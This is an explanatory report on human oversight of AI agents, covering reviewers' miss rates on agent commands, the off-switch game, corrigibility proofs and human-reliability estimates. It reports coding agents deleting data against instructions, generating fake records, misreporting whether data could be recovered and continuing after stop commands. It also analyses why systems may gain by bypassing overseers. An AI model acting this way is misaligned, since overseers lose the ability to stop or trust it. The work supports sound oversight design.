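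At one proposal a minute, the reviewer at the database company passes her fiftieth prompt within an hour of starting work. If she caught only 5 per cent of harmful actions after that, 19 of the 20 proposed each month would take effect. Nobody knows whether the 5 per cent figure applies to her work, and there are several reasons for caution.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. A programmer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a command carefully and a better idea of which files matter, so real users may catch more than 13.6 per cent. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

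Fatigue is a likely cause of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, and it would fit what Mackworth found, but part of the fall may come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, not from the same people early and late. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up a larger share of those who met the command late.

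A hit rate of 13.6 per cent does not by itself show whether the testers had a high threshold for rejecting commands or had stopped reading them. Claude Code's users reject about 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, a reviewer with a sensitivity (d) of 2 would have caught 55 per cent of the dangerous ones. Catching 13.6 per cent implies a d of about 0.8. The dangerous commands were supposed to be obvious, so the low d suggests that many testers did not read them. The calculation is rough because the 3 per cent comes from other people doing other work, but it points to inattention as well as a reluctance to reject.

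The classifier's 89 per cent should also be interpreted cautiously, because obvious dangers are the easiest to block. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted in employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17 per cent. The sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Anthropic calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The company has made it the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

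### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model scored each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

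Unlike the participants in the experiment, these were real users working on their own projects. But they were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier. The way sessions were flagged could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower in auto mode even if auto mode is no safer.

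Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier account. This alone is little evidence of careless review, because most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is more telling that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they must have read it to do so. A plan arrives once, at a natural break in the work, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day.

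Many users have also arranged to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on its programmers to approve each action should find out how many of them still get the prompts.

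### What people do when they supervise agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used programming agents. Most spent time on instructions and plans before the agent started and on checking its output afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. When they did, they usually glanced at the log or looked because something seemed odd, such as a task taking unusually long.

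Checking the output was hard because the developers had not written the code themselves. One wanted to change a font size and spent a good while working out where to do it. Asking the agent to fix a fault brought more reading, since it might have altered other parts of the program in the process. Some developers did read everything, especially when the code had to fit into a larger system, but many relied on one or more of four shortcuts:

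- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the output, or a summary of it, for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

Each shortcut saves time and leaves a particular kind of fault undetected. A good plan does not help if the agent departs from it halfway through. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, and if the agent wrote them, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Skimming works best for obvious faults. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects removes the check where the developer is least able to notice an error. One developer gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, but two agents can also miss the same fault.

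Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because reading everything would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. Their interviews show the kinds of shortcuts experienced people take, but not how common each one is. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check than long ones.

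Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm had it carry out several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had not found the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

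The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the agent's work. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a flowchart of its steps seemed to encourage this reasoning. Participants caught only 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the two designs were tested on different questions.

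For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around such a list and compared it with the original display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the old one, too small a difference to mean much. Judging from the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they caught an error, they did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

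The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But it shows why a company should not judge a review screen by whether its reviewers like it or feel sure of their decisions. A clearer display made participants more confident in decisions where they had missed errors, perhaps because it put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met.

Reviewing and approving agents' work becomes harder as they produce more of it. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company in which generative AI greatly increased productivity but also brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions. It adds that Amazon has reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Senior engineers bring more knowledge to each review, but the extra work falls on fewer people.

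If the customer database agent doubled its output to 20,000 proposals a month, the reviewer would have half a minute for each. She would receive 40 harmful proposals a month, assuming their share stayed the same. If the shorter time also raised her miss rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the number of harmful actions taking effect would rise fourfold, from two a month to eight.

### Signs that review has become nominal

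Review becomes nominal when a person still approves each item but her approval no longer depends on its contents. Managers can look for signs of this in records that most approval systems already keep, although no single figure is enough to prove it.

The approval rate is the easiest measure to obtain and the easiest to misread. In the customer database, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 per cent of proposals, and one who never looked would approve 100 per cent. It is more useful to check when the rate changes. If a new version of the agent proposes far more bad merges and the reviewer goes on approving the same share, she is probably not reading them. A rate that climbs through the day or rises just before a deadline also suggests that something other than the proposals is affecting her decisions. The manager should read a sample of her rejections too, because a reviewer who rejects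 20 proposals a month may be rejecting good ones and approving bad ones.

The time spent on an item can show that a proper review was impossible, since nobody can check a merge of 300 records in four seconds. An average hides such cases, so the manager should compare the time spent on simple and complicated proposals. If both take four seconds, or if approvals come in rapid bursts, the reviewer is probably approving items just to clear the queue. A long time is much weaker evidence of a proper review, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else. Reviewers who do use the time can still miss errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, graders used their full three minutes on each story and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

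Faults discovered after a reviewer has approved them are the most direct evidence of mistakes in review. Suppose that in one month she correctly rejects five harmful actions, and customers' complaints later reveal ten that she approved. Her miss rate was at least 10 in 15, or 67 per cent, and higher if some harm remains undiscovered. For each of these faults, the manager should reconstruct what she saw at the time. If the screen showed the order from last week, she overlooked it or gave it too little weight. If the order was in a database she could not open, she lacked the evidence she needed. When few faults surface, the company can plant known ones, as the next sections discuss.

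When an AI advises a clinician, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Comparing them shows how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, which final decisions alone would not show. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a comparison of this kind showed that a language model's help cut junior physicians' most common error from 88 cases to 21, but that they also got 33 of 800 readings wrong with the AI that they had got right without it. If a reviewer's final decision always matches the AI's, whatever she first wrote down, she is no longer acting as a separate check.

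## Mistakes in correcting or stopping the system

An overseer who spots a fault still has to correct or stop the system. This can fail in four ways: nobody intervenes, somebody intervenes too late, somebody makes the wrong intervention, or the system does not carry out the right one. Each failure needs a different fix, so an organisation that records only that "the stop failed" will not know which fix to make.

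### Four ways an intervention can fail

People may not intervene because no single step looks bad enough. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an entrepreneur who spent days building software with Replit's coding agent. He wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and generated 4,000 fake user records. Huang argues that people authorise a task while the agent chooses the individual operations. Each operation may be plausible and the harm may appear only in the combined result, so a log can contain dozens of approvals even though nobody approved that result.

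When someone intervenes, the damage depends on the total delay. Suppose the company with the customer database lets its agent apply a faulty batch of merges at 60 records a minute. If an alarm takes ten minutes to reach an employee, she takes five minutes to decide, and the stop takes one more minute to work, the agent will have changed 960 records. Cutting her decision time to one minute would spare 240 records. Getting the alarm to her in two minutes would spare 480.

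The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania is an example of the wrong intervention. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in one reactor's cooling system stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but the indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Emergency pumps automatically began to replace the lost water. The operators had no direct reading of the water level around the reactor core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. They concluded that the system was getting too full and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and about half the core melted.

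This was a false stop, because the operators held back a safety system that was responding correctly. It was largely a misjudgement. Other readings indicated a leak, but the operators did not put them together, and the instruments they trusted most were misleading. An indicator of the valve's actual position would have helped them, but watching the same level gauge more carefully would not have.

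A correct and timely intervention can still fail if the system does not carry it out. In another case that Huang describes, a researcher at Meta gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting messages until she terminated the process by hand.

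The stop commands were messages that worked only if the agent acted on them, whereas terminating the process did not require its cooperation. Huang's essay, which retells other people's reports, does not explain why the commands failed. Perhaps the software held them until the agent had finished its task, which would be an ordinary engineering fault. If the agent received them and carried on, the problem is harder, because its designers would need to know what could give a system a reason to ignore a stop command.

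### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple model. A system aims to maximise value for a person but is unsure how much an action it is considering is worth to her. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

Let A be the expected gain from good actions, which is the chance that an action is good times the average benefit of a good action. Let B be the expected loss from bad ones. If an action has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 50, A is 9 and B is 5.

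Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth A − B, or 4. A person who never errs would allow every good action and stop every bad one, so deferring to her is worth A, or 9. Deferring is worth more than acting at once by B, the harm she prevents. With such an overseer, the system never gains by disabling the switch, however confident it is that the action is good.

Now suppose she errs at a rate q, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions go ahead with probability 1 − q and bad ones with probability q, so deferring is worth

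(1 − q)A − qB.

At q = 0.2 this is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 5, or 6.2, which is still better than acting. Deferring beats acting when (1 − q)A − qB is greater than A − B, which simplifies to

q < B / (A + B).

Here the threshold is 5/14, or about 0.36. If she errs more often than that, her decisions make the outcome worse on average, and a system that maximises her expected benefit has an incentive to bypass her. The threshold falls as the system improves. If B were 1 instead of 5, it would be 0.1.

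Overseers rarely make both kinds of error equally often. With a miss rate m and a false-stop rate f, deferring is worth (1 − f)A − mB. An illustrative calculation can use the 86.4 per cent miss rate from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands and count the 3 per cent of prompts that Claude Code users reject as false stops, although these figures do not describe any real overseer. Deferring is then worth 0.97 × 9 − 0.864 × 5, or about 4.4.

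That is only 0.4 more than acting without a check, whereas a perfect overseer would add 5. If the staff time needed to review each action were worth more than 0.4, this check would not be worth having. If the false-stop rate rose to 8 per cent and the miss rate stayed the same, the check would do more harm than good even if reviews took no staff time.

Constant error rates are a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mainly when little is at stake. In their model, the chance that a person allows an action worth U is

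1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a higher β means less reliable judgement. With β at 10, she allows an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time, but an action worth −50 only 0.7 per cent of the time. She errs in about 24 per cent of cases overall, yet deferring to her is worth 6.5. It would be worth 5.6 if she made the same share of errors regardless of the stakes.

This assumption is generous to overseers. The stakes at Three Mile Island were very high, but the operators still made the wrong choice because they misread the state of the plant. The people in Anthropic's test also allowed most of the dangerous commands.

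### Why confidence weakens deference

The system's own confidence matters too. If its belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here c is the chance that the person overrides what the system would otherwise have done, and s is the average rate at which her chance of allowing an action rises with its value. The first term is the value the system gains because her overrides are not random but carry information about what she wants. The second is the value it would lose if they were random. As σ² approaches zero, the information becomes worthless to the system and only the loss remains. A system that is certain of an action's value therefore has a reason to defer to a person only if she never errs.

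*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a system that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a system that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

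Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that an agent which treats its goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected, benefits from anything that makes an override less likely. Even an agent whose goal is human welfare could have this incentive, because it could make an override less likely without harming anyone. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such agents are.

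### Whether a system should follow a correction it judges mistaken

In the off-switch game, a system defers to a person because her judgement is useful to it. Researchers disagree about what the system should do when it calculates that her judgement is wrong.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine the drawbacks of obedience by modelling a system that infers what a person wants from her orders and then decides whether to obey. This inference is difficult because people make mistakes. If the system's model of her is correct, acting on its best estimate of what she wants is on average at least as good as following every order, and better if she sometimes gives a wrong one. The worse her orders are, the more the system can eventually gain by disobeying some of them, although it also learns more slowly what she wants. The paper's example is a self-driving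 car that should not let a child switch it to manual control by accident.

A system may resist a correct order if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a manager orders the database agent to keep a dormant account because the law requires the company to retain the account's records. If the agent's model covers only duplicates and account activity, the order looks like an error. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, systems whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Systems with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

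Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the system obeys every order and checks how often its model can explain the order. If the model often fails to do so, the system should go on obeying. They conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a hypothetical case in which one programming error removes the system's reason to obey. The system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows the risky option's actual value and tells the system which option to take. In one case in ten, a programmer has entered a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty system takes the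 risky option whatever the person orders.

In 5 per cent of cases, the system has the sign error and the risky option is worth −50, which reduces the expected value by 2.5. The other cases cannot make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. A shutdown command does not help if the system decides whether to follow it. If a fixed rule makes the system shut down on command, the person can order the safe option and shut the system down if it disobeys. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the danger returns if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the command works.

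A trial period would not catch every error of this kind. Carey describes a system that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It appears to predict the person's orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then keeps performing the bad action. Carey wants designers to put shutdown in a small separate module that they can verify thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system should also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module.

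*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general reason why correction should not depend on the system's agreement. If programmers misstate a system's goal, the system will usually calculate that changing the goal would be a loss. The paper calls a system corrigible if it accepts or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps itself and any systems it creates correctable.

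Uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make a system corrigible. For example, an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this better. It would investigate the question, but still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

Adjusting rewards is not an easy solution either. An agent that gets too little reward for shutting down gains by keeping people away from the button, and one that gets too much gains by making them press it. One proposed remedy is to give the agent, when someone shuts it down, the reward it would have expected if nobody had. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 on average. But if it builds a device that presses its own button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The reward for shutdown is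 then 10, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

A developer has to choose a policy before researchers settle these questions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning and oversight seems to conflict with its other values. Its reason is that training is imperfect and may give a model mistaken beliefs or harmful values without the model being aware of them. The drawback of this policy is that when Claude is right and the overseer is wrong, the mistaken correction stands.

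Anthropic does not ask Claude for blind obedience. Claude can raise concerns or decline to continue a task, but it should not actively work against an authorised person who tells it to stop. The company expects to give its models more freedom as methods for verifying their behaviour improve. It acknowledges that training does not always achieve the intentions described in the constitution. *It’s a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* raises the concern that teaching Claude to refuse clearly unethical corrections could make it less obedient in general.

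The case for obedience is strongest when nobody can independently check the system's judgement, because the fault people are trying to correct may also produce the judgement that the correction is mistaken. Obedience also does less harm when people can easily reverse a wrong stop. They could not reverse the damage at Three Mile Island, where holding back the pumps was dangerous. If an AI system controls something that cannot safely be left alone, it should warn the overseer what a stop will do and ask her to confirm. Its designers should also give her a safe state to switch to, so that she does not have to choose between full operation and a complete shutdown.

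### What a proof of corrigibility leaves to the overseer

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent that defers however unreliable the person is. The agent has five separate scores, which reward it for:

1. waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

Nayebi weights the scores so that doing the task better cannot make up for acting without approval, lying or causing irreversible effects.

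For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best strategy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. This holds even if the person often errs, because the agent is rewarded for waiting whatever she decides. The threshold in the off-switch game therefore no longer affects the agent's choice. But if she misses 86.4 per cent of harmful actions, the agent will wait for her every time and then carry out 86.4 per cent of its harmful proposals. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good.

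A real agent would have to learn the scores and would not learn them perfectly. Nayebi counts a failure if the agent acts without approval, switches itself off unprompted, lies or causes irreversible effects. The chance of this is at most

C × (control error + 4 × model error).

Control error is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and model error is the largest gap between the learned total score and the true one. C is 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃, where each Δ is a safety margin that depends on the weights. If each margin is at least 3, C is at most 1, and with both errors at 0.01 the chance of a failure is at most 5 per cent. But because model error is the largest gap across all possible situations, one unfamiliar case with a badly wrong score can make this limit useless, even if the scores are accurate on average.

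Nayebi also calculates how much error the agent can have before people might be worse off than if they had switched it off. Let M be the largest gain or loss the task can bring, and g the average gain when none of the failures occurs. The combined error, which is the control error plus four times the model error, must be no more than

g / ((M + g) × C).

In the off-switch example, M is 50. With a perfect overseer, g is 9, so if C is 1 the combined error can be up to 0.15. With the illustrative error rates, g is 4.4 and the limit falls to 0.08, so the agent has to be more accurate when the overseer is worse.

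To guarantee that g is not negative, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer, a condition taken from *Human Control* (2023). The overseer must switch the agent off whenever stopping it has a higher expected value, given what she knows, than letting it act. She does not need complete information, so a database reviewer who cannot see a customer's recent orders could meet the condition and still approve a harmful closure. But she must weigh the evidence correctly every time, so a reviewer who has stopped reading the proposals does not meet the condition.

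The guarantees are much weaker for a series of decisions. Nayebi's theorem then requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ). Here S is the sum of the five weights, the last multiplied by the task's largest possible value, and γ is how much each decision counts relative to the one before. One of the margins is always smaller than a quarter of S, so γ must be below one ninth. The upper limit on the chance of failure therefore grows at least ninefold with each extra decision, and even a limit of 0.1 per cent for one decision would exceed 100 per cent by the fifth. An agent might fail far less often, but the proof does not guarantee it.

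Nayebi also shows that no procedure can determine, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break these rules. Checks over a limited number of steps are still feasible, but the overseer's judgement remains a source of residual risk even for an agent that passes them.

### What to rehearse and record

Operators should rehearse stopping a system before they need to. At the database company, this means interrupting the agent halfway through a large merge in a test copy, at a time the person on duty does not expect.

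The operator should record who may stop the system, including someone for nights and holidays, and let them do so without a manager's permission. They also need a method that works without the agent's cooperation, such as ending its process or withdrawing its access to the database. Drills should use their own accounts and devices, since a password may have expired or the control may work only from the office.

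The record should give separate times for the alarm to reach the operator, for her to decide and for the stop to take effect, and the number of actions the agent completed in the meantime. The company can base the maximum total response time on how much damage it could repair. If it can restore 300 records by hand and the agent changes 60 a minute, the whole response can take no more than five minutes.

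The operator has to decide what state the stopped system should be left in. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of a building site should halt its heavy machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby. If an agent merging 300 records in a customer database is stopped after 120, a customer's orders could be left split between two accounts. The software should therefore either finish an interrupted merge or reverse all of it. Drills of the stop procedure should also check that the stop reaches any scheduled jobs and other agents that the agent has started.

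Finally, the operator should practise undoing a wrong stop. The record should state who may restart the system, what they must check first and where the software keeps the actions it has held back. Staff should test the backups themselves. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told the entrepreneur that he could not recover the deleted data.

After each real stop, the person who stopped the agent should write down what she saw and why she acted. If managers treat every wrong stop as misconduct, people will wait longer before making the next one. The company should also repeat the drill whenever it gives the agent a new tool or permission, because the existing stop may not cover it.

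## Estimating how often overseers will err

Suppose the company with the customer database wants to know whether one reviewer is enough. It needs to estimate how many of the 20 harmful actions proposed each month she will let through, and how many of those a second check would catch. It can calculate her error rate from tables that safety engineers compiled for industrial plants, use a rate measured elsewhere, or measure its own reviewer's rate. These methods can give very different answers. All of them start with a list of possible errors, because nobody can estimate the rate of an error they have not thought of.

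### Listing the possible errors

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method that examines each action a person or machine takes to control a process. The analyst asks whether harm could follow if the action is missing, is wrong, comes at the wrong time, stops too soon or continues too long. Older methods use similar lists. A review by HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre, describes several that check each step of a task for omissions, actions that come too early or too late, and the right action on the wrong object.

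For the database reviewer, the analyst can divide one approval into three steps and put the four questions to each.

| Step | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the affected records | She approves from the agent's summary | She reads the record of another customer with the same name | She reads them after clicking | She reads the first ten of 300 |
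| Check recent activity | She never opens the order history | She checks logins when orders matter | She checks the day before a new order arrives | She spends so long on one case that the next 20 get a few seconds each |
| Send the decision | She leaves the proposal open and the software approves it by default | She clicks "approve" when she means "reject" | She rejects the action after it has taken effect | She leaves a standing approval switched on after the batch it was meant for |

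For each entry, the analyst should also note the error's consequences and whether a later step could correct it. HFIDTC reproduces an example from the filling of a chlorine tanker. An operator might mistake the final weight alarm for the first one and cancel it. No later step would reveal this, and the tanker would overfill. In the database, a wrong click on a deletion is just as serious if the deletion takes effect at once and nobody looks at the record again.

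An analyst using the four questions finds misjudgements less reliably than slips and lapses. A reviewer who carries out every step correctly can still approve a harmful closure if the evidence is in a database she cannot see. The analyst therefore needs to ask what the reviewer must know at each step and whether the screen shows it.

### Calculating a probability with HEART

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at particular tasks. Its basic measure is the human error probability, which *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018) defines as the number of observed errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. The paper concludes from figures published by aviation, space and nuclear bodies that this probability usually lies between 0.001 and 0.1.

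If nobody has counted the errors, an analyst can use the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the engineer J. C. Williams first proposed in 1985. HEART lists nine types of task, each with a nominal probability of error, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a factor, the most by which it could multiply the nominal probability. The analyst chooses a task type, picks the conditions that apply, and judges what share of each condition's full effect is present, from 0 to 1. The estimate is then

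nominal probability × [(F₁ − 1) × s₁ + 1] × [(F₂ − 1) × s₂ + 1] × …,

where F is a condition's factor and s is its share. A share of 0 makes the bracket equal to 1, so the condition changes nothing, and a share of 1 makes it equal to the full factor.

The database reviewer's work resembles HEART's routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs little skill, which has a nominal probability of 0.02. She is short of time, a condition with a factor of 11, and the analyst judges the share to be 0.4. The signs of a harmful action are faint compared with everything else on the screen. HEART calls this a low signal-to-noise ratio and gives it a factor of 10, and the analyst puts the share at 0.2. The estimate is

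0.02 × (10 × 0.4 + 1) × (9 × 0.2 + 1) = 0.02 × 5 × 2.8 = 0.28.

At this rate she would miss between five and six of the 20 harmful actions each month. HEART's range for the nominal probability is 0.007 to 0.045, so the estimate could be anywhere from 10 to 63 per cent.

An analyst should check these numbers in more than one source, because published copies of the tables contain errors. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) lists the values used here but prints the lower end of the range as 0.07, which is higher than the upper end. HFIDTC has the correct range but omits a row of the table, so several descriptions have the wrong probabilities. It lists the routine task as 0.09 instead of 0.02. Anyone who copied that value would calculate an impossible error probability of 1.26.

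The shares affect the estimate even more, and analysts set them by judgement. Halving both shares in the example reduces the estimate to 11 per cent, and doubling both raises it to 83 per cent. With both at 1, the formula gives 2.2, so analysts have to cap the result at 1. Careful analysts could also disagree about which conditions apply. Someone could argue for including a mismatch between perceived and real risk (factor 4) or the lack of an obvious way to reverse an unintended action (factor 8). The task type already describes the work as rapid, so adding time pressure may count the same problem twice.

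HEART is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting the number of errors. In the example, removing the time pressure would cut the estimate from 28 to 5.6 per cent, whereas making the signs of harm clear would cut it to 10 per cent. The ranking depends on the shares the analyst chooses, but the analyst can state them so that others can challenge them.

### Why the measured miss rate is so much higher

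In Anthropic's test of people approving a programming agent's commands, the miss rate was 86.4 per cent, about three times the HEART estimate for the database reviewer. Although the two figures describe different people doing different work, the gap is a reason to doubt that tables drawn from plant operation can predict how well people check AI agents.

Most of HEART's task types describe a person carrying out an action, such as following a procedure to restore a system to its original state. A reviewer instead has to notice faults in an AI agent's proposals, most of which are sound. The closest match for working alongside automation is responding to a system's commands while an automated supervisor interprets the situation accurately. HEART gives this task an error probability of 0.00002. But when an AI agent proposes a harmful action, it has usually misinterpreted the situation, so this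 figure does not apply when the reviewer's judgement is most needed.

None of HEART's 38 conditions covers automation bias either, where a system is right so often that people stop checking it. HEART covers highly repetitive work with a low mental workload, but its factor for the first half-hour is only 1.1. Mackworth's volunteers missed about 1.7 times as many signals in later half-hours as in the first.

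Dividing errors by the wrong number of opportunities can make a poor reviewer look excellent. If the database reviewer misses 86.4 per cent of the 20 harmful actions proposed each month, about 17 get through. Dividing 17 by all 10,000 proposals gives an error rate of 0.17 per cent, which is within the range of 0.1 to 1 per cent that *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* gives for most safety-critical work. But she had only 20 opportunities to miss a harmful action. The other 9,980 proposals were opportunities for false stops, which the company should count separately.

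An analyst who already knew the measured miss rate could have matched it closely by doubling the shares. Without that knowledge, the analyst would have found no reason in HEART's tables to expect a rate this high.

### When a second check repeats the first

If one reviewer misses too much, a second can be added. How much this helps depends on how often the second catches what the first missed. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method developed for nuclear power stations, defines five levels of dependence between two human actions. For two reviewers who each have a miss rate p, it gives the following chances that the second will miss a fault the first has missed.

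| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | With p = 0.1 | Chance that both miss | Harmful actions a month that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 10% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 2 |

Each formula raises the second reviewer's miss rate from p towards 1. Low dependence closes a twentieth of the gap, moderate dependence a seventh, high dependence half and complete dependence all of it. With one reviewer, two harmful actions a month would get through. An independent second reviewer would reduce this to one every five months, but a highly dependent one would reduce it only to slightly more than one a month.

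The company has good reason to assume high dependence if both reviewers see the same ten-record screen and the second knows that the first has approved. It would have less reason to assume this if the second reviewer worked from the customer's order history and did not see the first decision.

The fractions have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park set out to revise the equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* because THERP's developers had assigned the fractions without supporting data. The equations are still a better starting point than simple multiplication, because the analyst must choose a level of dependence and defend it.

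A second reviewer also helps little if both reviewers miss most harmful actions. If each missed 86.4 per cent, two fully independent reviewers would together miss about 75 per cent, or 15 of the 20.

### A person and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers reviewed, so their misses can be compared. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people rejected only six that the classifier allowed.

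| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands (11.0 per cent), and the person alone missed 86.4 per cent. Together they missed 110 (10.4 per cent), so adding the person to the classifier reduced the number of misses by only six.

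At these rates, the reviewer working alone would miss about 17 of the 20 harmful actions proposed in the customer database each month, the classifier alone would miss 2.2, and the two together would miss 2.1. About once every nine months, the reviewer would stop a harmful action that the classifier had allowed. If she also rejected 3 per cent of harmless actions, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject, she would block about 300 harmless actions a month.

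Adding a person helped so little partly because people missed most dangerous commands. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 commands would still have got past both. The actual number was slightly higher because people were more likely to miss the commands that the classifier also missed. They rejected 14.6 per cent of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed.

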